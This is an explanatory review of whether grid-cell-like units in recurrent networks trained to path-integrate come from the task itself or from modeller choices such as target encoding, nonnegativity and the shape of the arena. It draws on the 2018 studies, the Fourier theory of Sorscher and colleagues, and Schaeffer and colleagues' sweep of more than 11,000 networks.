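# Do interpretable representations in trained networks reflect the task or the modeller's choices?

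## Grid cells, path integration and trained networks

Neural networks learn a task by adjusting many weights, and nobody decides in advance what their units will represent. Researchers sometimes find interpretable patterns in trained networks, such as units that respond to curves in an image or to one part of a room. These patterns may follow from the task, but they may also follow from something the researchers chose: the form of the answers they trained the network to give, the limits they put on its activity, its architecture, its random initial weights, or the tool they used to examine it.

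One long-running dispute on this question comes from neuroscience. Some networks trained to track a simulated animal's position from its movements develop units that are active at points forming a hexagonal pattern across the floor, much like grid cells in a rat's brain. Tracking position may require this pattern, which would help explain why it evolved. Or the pattern may come from the training set-up, and a network trained differently could do the same task without it.

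### Path integration and the grid code

Path integration, or dead reckoning, means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that starts at a known point x(0) and senses its velocity v can estimate its position as x(0) plus the sum of v·Δt over the short time steps since. This estimate uses no landmarks, so small errors in the sensed velocity accumulate until an external cue corrects them.

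Place cells and grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that carry information about position. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at one or a few locations. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations, arranged at the corners of equilateral triangles that cover the whole space the animal explores. The literature calls this lattice triangular or hexagonal, because each firing point has six equally distant nearest neighbours. Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014), in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, describe a grid cell by its spacing (the distance between firing points), its orientation (the direction of the lattice axes) and its phase (where the lattice sits on the floor). They also note that when the animal changes rooms, the firing locations of place cells reshuffle, apparently at random, while those of neighbouring grid cells keep their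 positions relative to one another.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, pick out four properties of the grid code that a theory should explain together:

1. Each cell fires on a hexagonal lattice of positions.
2. Grid cells come in modules. The cells of one module share a spacing and an orientation, and their lattices are shifted copies of each other that evenly cover all possible shifts.
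3. One animal has several modules with different lattices. In recordings of nearly 1,000 cells from 15 rats, which Moser and colleagues review, spacing changed in discrete steps in every animal, and they extrapolate to a total of probably fewer than ten modules.
4. Alongside the pure grid cells are conjunctive cells, which fire only when the animal is on the lattice and also heading in a particular direction.

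The second property suits path integration most directly. If a brain had only place cells, one per position, updating would be easy because the active cell and the step just taken determine which cell should fire next, but the animal would need a cell for every place it might visit. Cells with several scattered firing fields could encode far more positions as combinations, but they would need a separate rule for how each combination changes with each step. A grid module doesn't need these separate rules. A step north always shifts activity from a given cell to the same other cell, the one whose lattice lies one step further north, no matter which of the first cell's firing points the animal is standing on. Several modules together give each position its own combination of active cells.

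Conjunctive cells provide a mechanism for passing activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. In a continuous attractor network, the leading hand-built model, the connections between cells hold activity in a stable bump. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and each conjunctive cell excites a grid cell whose lattice is shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. When the animal moves east, the east-tuned conjunctive cells are more active and push the bump east. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing in real tissue match this pattern.

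Researchers disagree about how strongly experiments link grid cells to path integration. The 2014 review *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* reports that grid cells keep their firing patterns in the dark, which suggests that self-motion drives them, but that distant landmarks also orient the grid. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". They rely most on an experiment in which removing a glutamate receptor from the brain region containing grid cells disrupted those cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) cites what appears to be the same experiment but is more cautious, saying there is little direct evidence because grid cells are hard to separate cleanly from the tissue around them. If grid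 cells in the brain mainly did something other than path integration, a network trained only to path-integrate would be the wrong place to look for their origin.

### Training a network to track position

Hand-built attractor models show that grid cells can path-integrate, but not that grids are the best solution or even a likely one, because the modeller chose the connections to produce grid firing. Training a network and seeing what it learns looks like a fairer test.

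The usual choice is a recurrent network, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. In a standard version the update is

h(t+1) = f(W·h(t) + U·v(t) + b)

where h is the list of activities of the hidden units (those that are neither input nor output), v is the velocity input, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and f is a nonlinear function applied to each unit. Two common choices of f are tanh, which allows negative activity, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A further set of weights reads the output from h. Because the network receives only movements, it has to carry its estimate of position forward in h.

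Training adjusts the weights to reduce an objective, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Modellers often use regularisation, which adds penalties or disturbances to the objective or the training procedure to discourage some solutions, such as those with large weights or high activity. Hyperparameters are settings that the modeller fixes before training, such as the number of units or the strength of a penalty. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, including the initial weights, so two runs that differ only in seed start with different weights and can end with different ones.

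The modeller also has to choose a target encoding, the form in which the network must output its position. Path integration determines the correct position but not its format, which could be a pair of x and y coordinates or the activity of a few hundred simulated place cells, each with its own preferred location.

To see what a hidden unit has learned, researchers run the trained network along many simulated paths, divide the arena into small bins, and average the unit's activity over the time the simulated animal spends in each bin. This produces a rate map. Neuroscientists make the same kind of map from recorded spikes, so the two can be compared directly. Because a rate map averages over speeds, headings and routes, it shows where a unit tends to be active but not what makes it active there.

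### The two studies of 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units to output x and y coordinates from the speed and direction of movement. The objective penalised squared error in position, large input and output weights, and the squared activity of the units, which stood in for the energy used in firing. During training they also added noise to every unit and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90% in their example), so the network had to hold a position in memory despite the noise.

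Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks in square, triangular and hexagonal arenas and sorted the units' rate maps by appearance. Some units had several firing fields on a regular lattice. Others fired in parallel bands or along one wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. Wall-tuned units appeared early in training and grid-like units later, which is roughly the order in which border cells and grid cells mature in young rats.

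The lattice matched the brain less well, because its shape depended on the arena. Square arenas tended to give rectangular grids, while triangular and hexagonal arenas gave grids closer to triangular. Rats show triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei replied that laboratory rats have presumably lived in enclosures of other shapes, and suggested testing whether rats raised in a single square room would develop square grids. They also listed the lack of a range of grid spacings as a limitation.

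In the DeepMind-led study *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used a more elaborate network and a different training target. The simulated rat moved in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Its forward speed and turning velocity went into a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 128 hidden units, a recurrent network whose gates control what it stores and forgets. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 linear units, which drove 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. The correct activities of these output cells served as the training signal. Dropout silenced a random half of the linear layer at every time step. Banino and colleagues justified the place-cell target by noting that place and head-direction cells lie close to grid cells and appear earlier in rat pups.

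The trained network was off by 16 cm on average after a 15-second path, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) passed a threshold on the grid score, a measure of sixfold rotational symmetry in the rate map. Smaller shares resembled head-direction cells (10.2%) and border cells (8.7%). The spacings of the grid-like units fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio between neighbouring clusters was about 1.5, which is within the range reported for rodents. When Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of units passed the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. In the second half of the paper, they built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in mazes.

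This network seemed the closer match to the brain because its units showed hexagonal symmetry in a square room and more than one scale. But the cluster analysis measured only spacing, and a module also requires a common orientation and evenly spread shifts. Only 14 of the 129 grid-like units were also tuned to direction. Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. The grid-like units were also downstream of the recurrent layer, which performs the path integration, and had no connections back to it.

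### What the studies claimed

Cueva and Wei tentatively conclude that grid cells, border cells and the other cell types "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a brain region dominated by recurrent connections. Banino and colleagues claim more boldly that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In their supplement, they take the broader view that representations in a brain region such as the entorhinal cortex "arise as a consequence of optimizing for specific ethologically important objective functions", such as path integration.

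Sorscher and colleagues went further in an earlier paper, writing in the abstract that "such grids arise generically in biologically plausible neural networks trained to path integrate". In the first highlight of their 2023 article, they add a condition: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". They also explain this result with a mathematical theory of pattern formation. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) collected these statements and named their shared claim the path integration hypothesis. They reject it, mainly based on a sweep of more than 11,000 trained networks.

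The 2018 papers already gave reasons for caution about the word "generic". Both reported that grid-like units did not appear without regularisation. Cueva and Wei needed the metabolic cost and the noise, and Banino and colleagues needed constraints such as dropout. Both also cited Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), who trained LSTM networks on navigation tasks and reported no grid-like patterns. So even on the original evidence, the task alone was not sufficient to produce them. The 100 retrainings show only that the result survives a change of seed when the target encoding, architecture and dropout stay the same.

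Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, spikes use energy, and synapses are noisy, so a network with similar constraints is arguably a better model of the brain than one without them. Cueva and Wei took this position, and it is reasonable. But the claim is then about path integration under a particular set of constraints, rather than path integration in general, and each constraint needs its own justification.

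### Universality

The same kind of claim appears in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Researchers in that field call it universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is something in the input that a unit or combination of units responds to, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

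In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as one of three founding claims for the study of circuits. They had seen curve detectors form in four different families of image-recognition network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They argued that if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. They compared this to biology, where researchers would study a few species that mattered to them, rather than cells in general, if every species had cells with entirely different organelles.

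Research on toy models depends even more on universality. A toy model is a small network trained on a simple, fully known task so that researchers can analyse it completely. They mostly study such networks in the hope that their findings will carry over to the large models in use. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer. If it fails, they say, some general principles may survive, but the field should put its effort into automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

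Chughtai and colleagues also distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that common principles exist, which each network implements in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For path integration, the strong form implies that every competent network would develop grid-like units. The weak form requires only that they share some principle for updating position, even if one network implements it with hexagonal patterns and another with bands.

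Work on grid cells extends universality from artificial networks to brains. Olah and colleagues wrote that there would be extremely strong evidence for this extension if researchers discovered an unknown feature in an artificial network and biologists then found it in the brain. The grid-cell studies ran in the opposite order. Neuroscientists had described grid cells in 2005, so the modellers of 2018 knew which pattern to look for and could keep adjusting their set-ups until it appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that this often happened.

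### Tuning, geometry and algorithm

The claim that a network "learned grid cells" can be about the tuning of single units, the geometry of the population's activity, or the algorithm the network uses to update its estimate of position. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A rate map shows the tuning of a single unit, and the headline results of 2018 are of this kind. Population geometry describes the activity of all the units together. If a module has 149 cells, its activity at any moment is a point in a 149-dimensional space, and these points trace out a shape as the animal moves. For a grid module the expected shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because the pattern of activity repeats whenever the animal moves by one lattice spacing, so opposite edges of the repeating tile join up. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner,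 Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports this shape in recordings from rats, in all six modules examined.

They also found that the torus remained on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, even though the grid patterns of individual cells lost their strict regularity. A rate map made on that track would therefore have understated how ordered the population's activity was. The torus also remained during sleep, in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four of the six in slow-wave sleep.

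Banino and colleagues found their grid-like units in a linear layer with dropout. Without dropout, one could rotate the activity of such a layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them, and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read it out. The rate maps would all change, but the network's outputs and the shape of the population activity would stay the same. Dropout removes this freedom because it silences individual units, so it matters how information is divided among them. A constraint like this can therefore affect which single-unit patterns appear without changing the task.

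The algorithm is harder to establish than either, because it requires evidence about how the units act on one another. Cueva and Wei made a first attempt by examining the connections in their trained networks. Some of the units had grid-like rate maps, but the connections did not seem to resemble the wiring that standard attractor models need.

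## How the training target shapes the hidden units

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered one mathematical explanation for both the rectangular grids that Cueva and Wei found and the less regular patterns that Banino and colleagues found. Sorscher and colleagues developed the explanation further in their 2023 article.

The theory concerns the last step in these networks, in which a single layer of weights turns the hidden units' activity into the output. Regardless of how the network tracks position, its hidden units must carry patterns from which those weights can build the target, and the theory identifies which patterns do this best. It builds on *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016), which reported that a one-layer network could form hexagonal grids from simulated place-cell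 activity without velocity input.

### Why hidden units learn waves

Suppose the target consists of many simulated place cells, and cell i has activity pᵢ(x) at location x. A single hidden unit with rate map g(x) connects to cell i with weight wᵢ, so on its own it produces the output wᵢ·g(x). The squared error over all cells and locations is

E = Σᵢ Σₓ [pᵢ(x) − wᵢ·g(x)]²

Only the shape of the map matters here, so we can fix its overall size by requiring the squares of g(x) to sum to 1. The best weight is then wᵢ = Σₓ pᵢ(x)·g(x), and substituting it gives

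E = constant − Σₓ Σₓ′ g(x)·C(x, x′)·g(x′), where C(x, x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x)·pᵢ(x′)

C is the target's spatial correlation matrix. Its entry for two locations is large if the same target cells are active at both, and negative if the cells active at one are suppressed at the other. The error is smallest when g is the leading eigenvector of C. An eigenvector is a map that only changes in size when multiplied by C, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. This calculation is called principal component analysis (PCA).

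Training approaches this map gradually. In the simplified learning equation that Sorscher and colleagues analyse, each eigenvector present in the unit's random initial map grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the fastest-growing one comes to dominate.

If all the target cells have the same tuning curve and their centres cover the arena evenly, the correlation between two locations depends only on the displacement between them. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix are plane waves, or parallel stripes across which activity rises and falls like a cosine. This is only approximately true near walls. Each wave has a wavevector k, which points across the stripes and has length 2π divided by the wavelength. The wave's eigenvalue is the power at k in one target cell's tuning curve, which is the squared magnitude of the curve's Fourier transform at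 k.

If the tuning curve is also round, its power depends on the length of the wavevector k but not on the direction of k. All waves of the same wavelength then have the same eigenvalue, and their wavevectors form a ring. The shape of the target determines which ring is strongest.

### A worked example

A difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. At distance r from a cell's preferred location, its activity is

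p(r) = a·exp(−r²/2σ₁²) − b·exp(−r²/2σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the width of the centre, σ₂ is the width of the surround, and a and b are their amplitudes. The surround ratio here means σ₂/σ₁, a ratio of standard deviations. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete use the same definition in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022).

Take widths of 12 and 24 cm, so the surround ratio is 2. In two dimensions the volume under a Gaussian is proportional to its amplitude times its width squared. The centre and surround therefore have equal volumes if the centre is four times as tall. The Fourier transform is then proportional to

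exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0, because the two volumes cancel, and it falls back towards zero at high frequencies, because neither Gaussian has fine detail. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak in between:

k² = 2·ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²) = 2·ln 4 / (576 − 144) = 2.773 / 432 = 0.00642

So k is about 0.080 radians per cm, and the wavelength, 2π/k, is about 78 cm. In a triangular lattice made from three such waves, the rows of firing points are one wavelength apart. Neighbouring points are 2/√3 times as far apart as the rows, so the lattice spacing is about 91 cm.

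The Fourier transform of a single Gaussian, exp(−σ²k²/2), peaks only at k = 0, which corresponds to a uniform map.

A DoG with equal amplitudes also fails, though its tuning curve still has a centre and a surround. The wide surround now has four times the volume of the centre, so the transform is proportional to

σ₁²·exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − σ₂²·exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The Fourier transform of the equal-amplitude target equals 144 − 576 = −432 at k = 0 and has a second peak of only 43 at k = 0.113. Power is the square of these values, so zero frequency has about 100 times the power of the ring at k = 0.113. The equal-amplitude target has no power at 0.080 radians per cm, where the equal-volume target is strongest.

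| Target | Strongest frequency (radians per cm) | Power at zero frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 12 cm | 0 | Maximum; there is no ring |
| DoG, 12 and 24 cm, equal volumes | 0.080 | None |
| DoG, 12 and 24 cm, equal amplitudes | 0 | About 100 times that of the ring at 0.113 |

The volumes don't have to be exactly equal. With these widths, the ring is stronger than zero frequency as long as the centre is roughly 3 to 16 times as tall as the surround. But above a ratio of about 13, the wavelength is longer than the 2.2-metre arena that most of these studies use. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that the amplitudes that work span less than a factor of ten.

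A difference of softmaxes (DoS) automatically gives the centre and surround Gaussians nearly equal volumes. At each location, it divides each target cell's centre Gaussian by the sum of all the target cells' centre Gaussians, does the same for the surround Gaussians, and subtracts the second result from the first. If the cells are numerous and evenly spread, each sum is roughly proportional to the square of the Gaussian's width, so the division leaves both Gaussians with about the same volume. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the 2019 paper and two related ones described a DoG with equal amplitudes, while the code behind them used a DoS. By the theory's own mathematics, the DoG described in the papers should not produce grids, whereas the DoS in the code can. The 2023 article gives the DoS formula.

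The formula for k also shows that the lattice spacing scales with the width of the target cells. For a surround ratio of 2, the predicted spacing is 7.5 times σ₁. Dordek and colleagues, who use this ratio in their examples, measured the spacing over a range of widths and fitted a line with a slope of 7.5. A researcher who chooses the width of the simulated place cells therefore also sets the grid spacing.

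### How nonnegative activity selects hexagons

The ring fixes the wavelength but not the pattern. One wave from the ring makes stripes, two at right angles make a square lattice, three spaced 60 degrees apart make a hexagonal one, and many in random directions make an irregular pattern. All of these patterns reproduce the target equally well.

Requiring activity to be nonnegative breaks the tie between stripes, square lattices and hexagonal patterns in favour of the hexagonal one. Suppose each wave ranges from −1 to 1. A single wave forms stripes. Two waves at right angles form a square lattice that ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60 degrees, with their crests aligned, form a hexagonal pattern that reaches 3 at its peaks but only −1.5 in its troughs, because the three waves never all reach their minimum in the same place. After the patterns are rescaled to the same overall strength, the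 deepest trough is −1.22 for the hexagonal pattern, −1.41 for stripes and −2 for the square lattice, so the hexagonal pattern needs the smallest upward shift to become nonnegative.

Sorscher and colleagues derive this more generally. They add a small penalty on negative activity to the objective and expand it in powers of g. The constant term doesn't affect the pattern, the linear term affects only the map's average, and the squared term is the same for all waves on the ring. The cubic term is the first that distinguishes between patterns, and it contributes only where three wavevectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. Reversing a wavevector doesn't change how the wave looks, so the triangle corresponds to three sets of stripes crossing at 60 degrees.

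Rectification, like any nonlinearity with a cubic term of this kind, favours hexagons because it treats a map differently from the same map with its sign reversed. A tanh unit does not favour hexagons, since tanh is symmetric about zero.

The proof assumes a weak penalty and a single hidden unit. With many units, the network also uses waves from neighbouring rings, which makes non-equilateral triangles possible. Sorscher and colleagues compared a few such cases and found that stripes combined with a wave of twice the frequency score at most 1.5 on the cubic term, against 1.63 for the equilateral triangle. In their simulations with many units, a large share of the maps were still hexagonal.

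Dordek and colleagues obtained the same lattice by requiring the weights from place cells to the output unit to be nonnegative. They used this constraint because most of the corresponding synapses in the brain are excitatory. They compared how much power different nonnegative patterns could place on the ring. They proved that square and striped patterns cannot exceed 0.25 on their scale, and by numerical search they found a hexagonal pattern that scores 0.2558. This small advantage, about 2%, was enough to produce hexagonal patterns in simulation. Over about 1,500 runs, the average grid score was 1.07 with nonnegative weights and 0.30 without the constraint. Networks started from square or striped patterns also became hexagonal.

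### Three architectures, one sequence of patterns

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on the one-layer network of Dordek and colleagues, the LSTM of Banino and colleagues, and a simple recurrent network. The one-layer network received or reconstructed place-cell activity directly, while the other two had to path-integrate from velocity.

All three gave the same sequence of results. With a Gaussian target and no constraint, the hidden units developed square grids. With a centre-surround target, they developed irregular, roughly periodic patterns. When Sorscher and colleagues kept the centre-surround target and added nonnegativity, the units developed regular hexagonal grids. In the simple recurrent network, they added nonnegativity just by replacing tanh with ReLU, and a penalty on negative activity had the same effect.

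This agreement between architectures is good evidence that the shared output problem matters more than the details of the network. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the target. According to the methods of the 2023 article, the LSTM that produced square grids also differed from the one with the centre-surround (DoS) target in optimiser, learning rate, number of units and length of training. Sorscher and colleagues describe the targets that gave squares as broad, but the Gaussian in that LSTM run was only 5 cm wide, while the centre of the DoS target was 20 cm wide. According to the theory, the missing surround matters more than the difference in width.

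The 2019 paper reports that very narrow Gaussian targets, as sharp as those of Banino and colleagues (about 1 cm² in area), produced irregular patterns without any surround. A Gaussian that narrow has nearly equal power over a wide range of frequencies, so no small set of waves stands out.

Sorscher and colleagues also used the simple network to separate the effect of nonnegativity from that of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the recurrent weights. They removed a wall of the arena after training and let the simulated animal walk through the gap. In the network of Banino and colleagues, the hidden units usually froze at the values they had at the boundary. In the simple network, stronger weight decay improved tracking outside the arena, until it was so strong that training failed.

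Nonnegativity affected the grid scores. ReLU networks, whose activations are nonnegative, had higher average scores than tanh networks at every strength of weight decay, but both kinds could track position accurately inside the arena. The hexagonal pattern was therefore unnecessary for good performance on the training task, and tracking error alone could not show which networks had grids.

### Patterns that come from the box

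The square grids depend more on the room than on the target. In an idealised square room whose opposite edges join, only waves that fit a whole number of times across the room are possible. If the target's power is concentrated near zero frequency, the strongest non-constant waves are the longest ones that fit. These run parallel to the walls and combine into a square lattice. A target with a ring of power at higher frequency allows waves in more directions, because the ring passes close to more of the possible waves.

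The plane-wave argument offers an explanation for Cueva and Wei's square grids that differs from their own suggestion about the enclosures in which laboratory rats grow up. However, Sorscher and colleagues replaced the coordinate target with simulated place cells when they reproduced that study. The correlation between two pairs of coordinates depends on where the two points are as well as on their separation, so the argument applies to the original networks only by analogy.

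The shape of the box can also produce a result that matches a biological finding. Rats have grid modules whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4, and Dordek and colleagues found two clusters of spacings with the same ratio when they gave their network 50 outputs. They presented this as agreeing with the recordings, while noting that rats have more than two modules. The 2019 theory suggests that the network's ratio comes from the geometry of the box. The shortest wavevectors in a square box have relative lengths 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8, so the first two steps are each a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Sorscher and colleagues observed peaks at these ratios in their own simulations and warned that they come from an "ad hoc modelling decision" to use a square, periodic environment.

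### Whether the target already contains the grid

The theory can be read as explaining when grids appear. It accounts for square, irregular and hexagonal patterns with the same few quantities, and it identifies the condition missing from the earlier networks. Sorscher and colleagues point out that the target need not be place cells, since any stable set of spatial responses with the same correlation structure would work as well. If the brain needs to produce such a set with nonnegative firing and little total activity, hexagonal grids are a good way to do it.

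Schaeffer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from much of the same mathematics. They argue that researchers' choices "implicitly made the known tuning shapes of grid cells part of the target". The target selects one spatial frequency, rectification turns that frequency into a hexagonal lattice, and the width of the target cells sets the spacing. If so, researchers learn little about path integration from a network that reproduces these properties.

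Sorscher and colleagues drew a parallel in 2019 that strengthens this objection. They showed that their learning equation is almost identical to the equation for activity in a hand-built attractor network, with the target's correlation matrix in place of the recurrent connections. They saw this as unifying two kinds of model. But researchers had turned to trained networks to avoid building in centre-surround connections by hand, and here the modeller has put the same structure into the target.

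Both sides can accept the derivation, so the dispute depends on whether there is independent evidence for such a target. Recordings of place cells do not provide that evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues note that place cells have no inhibitory surround and vary in the size and number of their firing fields. Dorrell and Whittington agree that plain Gaussians fit place cells better. They are less troubled that only a narrow range of parameters works, since the brain could use those parameters, but they see no evidence at present for the link between place and grid cells that the theory requires.

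There are two possible defences. First, Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as a pattern of input to the place cells, in which grid cells excite those that represent the current position and inhibit their neighbours. Recordings of place-cell firing alone would not rule this out. Second, Dordek and colleagues showed that grids can form without a surround if something else removes the average from place-cell activity. Their one-layer network formed hexagonal grids from ordinary Gaussian place cells when it received changes in their activity over time, or when the output unit adapted to its own recent firing. Both operations suppress low frequencies, as a surround does. These results make the required spectrum more biologically plausible, but they come from a network that received place-cell activity as input, so they do not justify training a path integrator to output a DoS.

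The theory also leaves out how a recurrent network moves its patterns as the animal walks, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. It treats the hidden layer as if it only had to fit a fixed set of maps. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether networks trained to path-integrate behave as the theory predicts, and the sweep of more than 11,000 networks provides them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude from their own tests that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

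### What path integration adds

The one-layer network of Dordek and colleagues forms hexagonal grids even though it never has to update a position. Sorscher and colleagues accept it as a counterexample to the idea that grid cells by themselves imply path integration. According to the 2019 paper, the theory applies to any continuous variables, not just spatial ones, and networks trained to track the pitch and volume of a sound should behave the same way.

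Path integration seems to change how the grids are oriented relative to one another. Dorrell and Whittington report that models without it produce hexagonal maps whose orientations fall into two groups about 30 degrees apart, which recordings from animals do not show. Recurrent networks that must produce the same kind of target by path integration develop a single set of grids with aligned axes. Dorrell and Whittington argue that differently rotated grids are useful for encoding position alone, because two locations that produce the same response in one unit can produce different responses in another. Shifted copies of one lattice are useful for path integration because they simplify updating. On this evidence, the target and nonnegativity explain the hexagonal shape of each map, while the task helps to explain the shared orientation within a module.

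## The sweep of 11,000 path-integrating networks

If path integration alone leads to grid cells, most networks that learn to path-integrate should have grid-like units, whatever form their answers take. In *No Free Lunch*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with a sweep. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the settings systematically, and asked how likely a successful path integrator is to develop grid-like units.

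### What the sweep varied

Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, and had to output its position at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues reused code from earlier studies and varied most of the choices a modeller makes.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Simple recurrent network, LSTM, and two other gated networks (GRU and UGRNN) |
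| Activation function | Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, linear |
| Optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) | SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Target encoding | x and y coordinates, polar coordinates, or a population of Gaussian, DoG or DoS cells |
| Objective | Squared error for x and y coordinates, distance error for polar coordinates, cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch between distributions) for cell populations |
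| Other training settings | Dropout, initialisation, weight decay, seed |
| Cell populations only | Width of the cells, uniform or mixed widths, surround ratio, relative height of centre and surround, number of firing fields per cell |

Trying every combination of settings would have taken too much computing, so Schaeffer and colleagues stayed close to those used in earlier papers and searched most thoroughly around the ones that had produced grids. This should have made grids more common than in an unbiased search.

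A network passed if the position decoded from its output was within 10 cm of the true position. Schaeffer and colleagues call this performance "optimal", although an error of 9 cm counts the same as an error of 2 cm.

A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one of its hidden units (typically 1,024) had a grid score above a threshold. Requiring only one unit was lenient, although the threshold in the main comparison, 0.8, was stricter than those used in earlier modelling studies. A high score does not guarantee a lattice. Some of the best-scoring units in networks with Gaussian targets had a roughly triangular pattern that did not repeat across the arena. The count is therefore an upper limit on how many networks had grid cells.

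### Results by target

Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had possible grid-like units, according to *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a news article from Fiete's institute at MIT, the McGovern Institute. In an online summary, Schaeffer and colleagues put the second figure at under 10%. So roughly 9,000 of the 11,000 networks tracked position without a single unit that passed the threshold.

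The target encoding largely determined which networks developed grids. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, or distance and direction from a central point, did not develop them. In some runs, Schaeffer and colleagues spread the coordinates over as many as 512 outputs, each a random weighted sum of x and y, and still found no grids, so the small number of outputs was not the reason.

Gaussian populations did not produce lattices either, even though they resemble place cells more closely than coordinates do. Only DoS targets reliably produced hexagonal or square lattices in some networks.

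In 2018, Cueva and Wei found grids in networks trained to output coordinates. The sweep did not, but it also did not reproduce their combination of noise, an activity penalty and long stretches without speed input. It therefore shows that coordinates do not generally lead to grids, but does not refute their result.

Earlier evidence pointed the same way. Kanitscheider and Fiete had trained recurrent networks to locate themselves in several environments and infer from ambiguous cues which one they were in. The networks solved these harder navigation problems without developing grid-like units. Fiete is also an author of the sweep, so both results come from the same research group, but the earlier one predates the 2018 papers and the dispute about them.

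### One spacing, set by the modeller

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the networks that did have grids. They kept the DoS target, varied the width of its cells, and ran three networks at each width. In almost every run the grid spacings formed a single cluster, so the network had learned one module rather than several. Wider target cells gave grids with wider spacing, as the Fourier theory predicts.

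Each network had only one module, so Schaeffer and colleagues could compare spacings only between networks trained with neighbouring target widths. The ratios of these spacings were closer to 1 than to the rat's 1.4. This is a weak test, since the ratios depend on which widths the researchers tried. It does show that nothing in these networks fixes the ratio, so a match with the rat would not have been a prediction.

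### Targets more like place cells

In a DoS population, every cell has one field, all fields are the same size, and the cells cover the arena evenly. Real place cells can have several fields of different sizes, and as a population they over-represent borders, landmarks and places where the animal finds rewards.

To test whether this tidiness matters, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the settings that worked best for grids: ReLU units, a target width of 12 cm and a surround ratio of 2. They then gave each target cell four fields on average, with widths drawn from 6 cm to 1 metre and surround ratios from 1.25 to 4.5. The networks still tracked position as accurately as before, but they no longer developed grids.

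Sorscher and colleagues' theory could explain the loss of grids, because mixed widths spread the target's power over many wavelengths, so no single ring dominates. Extra fields at random positions should matter less, because their effects on the correlation matrix average out across many cells. The main comparison changed both together, so it does not show how much each contributed. A range of widths up to 1 metre, nearly half the length of the arena, is also a large change. Even so, the result weakens the claim that DoS cells are a harmless simplification of place cells, because making them more realistic removed the grids.

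### One run in 1,086

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on the equal-height DoG that the earlier papers described, with a range of widths and surround ratios. None developed grids, as the theory predicts.

They then varied the relative heights of the centre and surround, keeping the two widths at values that worked well for DoS targets. No lattices appeared outside the range where the theory allows them. The theory predicts that most networks within that range should develop lattices, but most had grid scores no better than those of filtered noise.

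A denser search inside the range gave 1,086 runs, including some whose heights closely matched the DoS. Only one run did at least as well as the DoS networks. Its target's centre was about 3.57 times as tall as the surround, close to the ratio of 4 that balances their volumes when the surround is twice as wide. Two other runs differed from it only in the seed, and both scored poorly. A researcher who had trained only one of these three networks could have reported either that this target produces grids or that it does not, depending on the seed.

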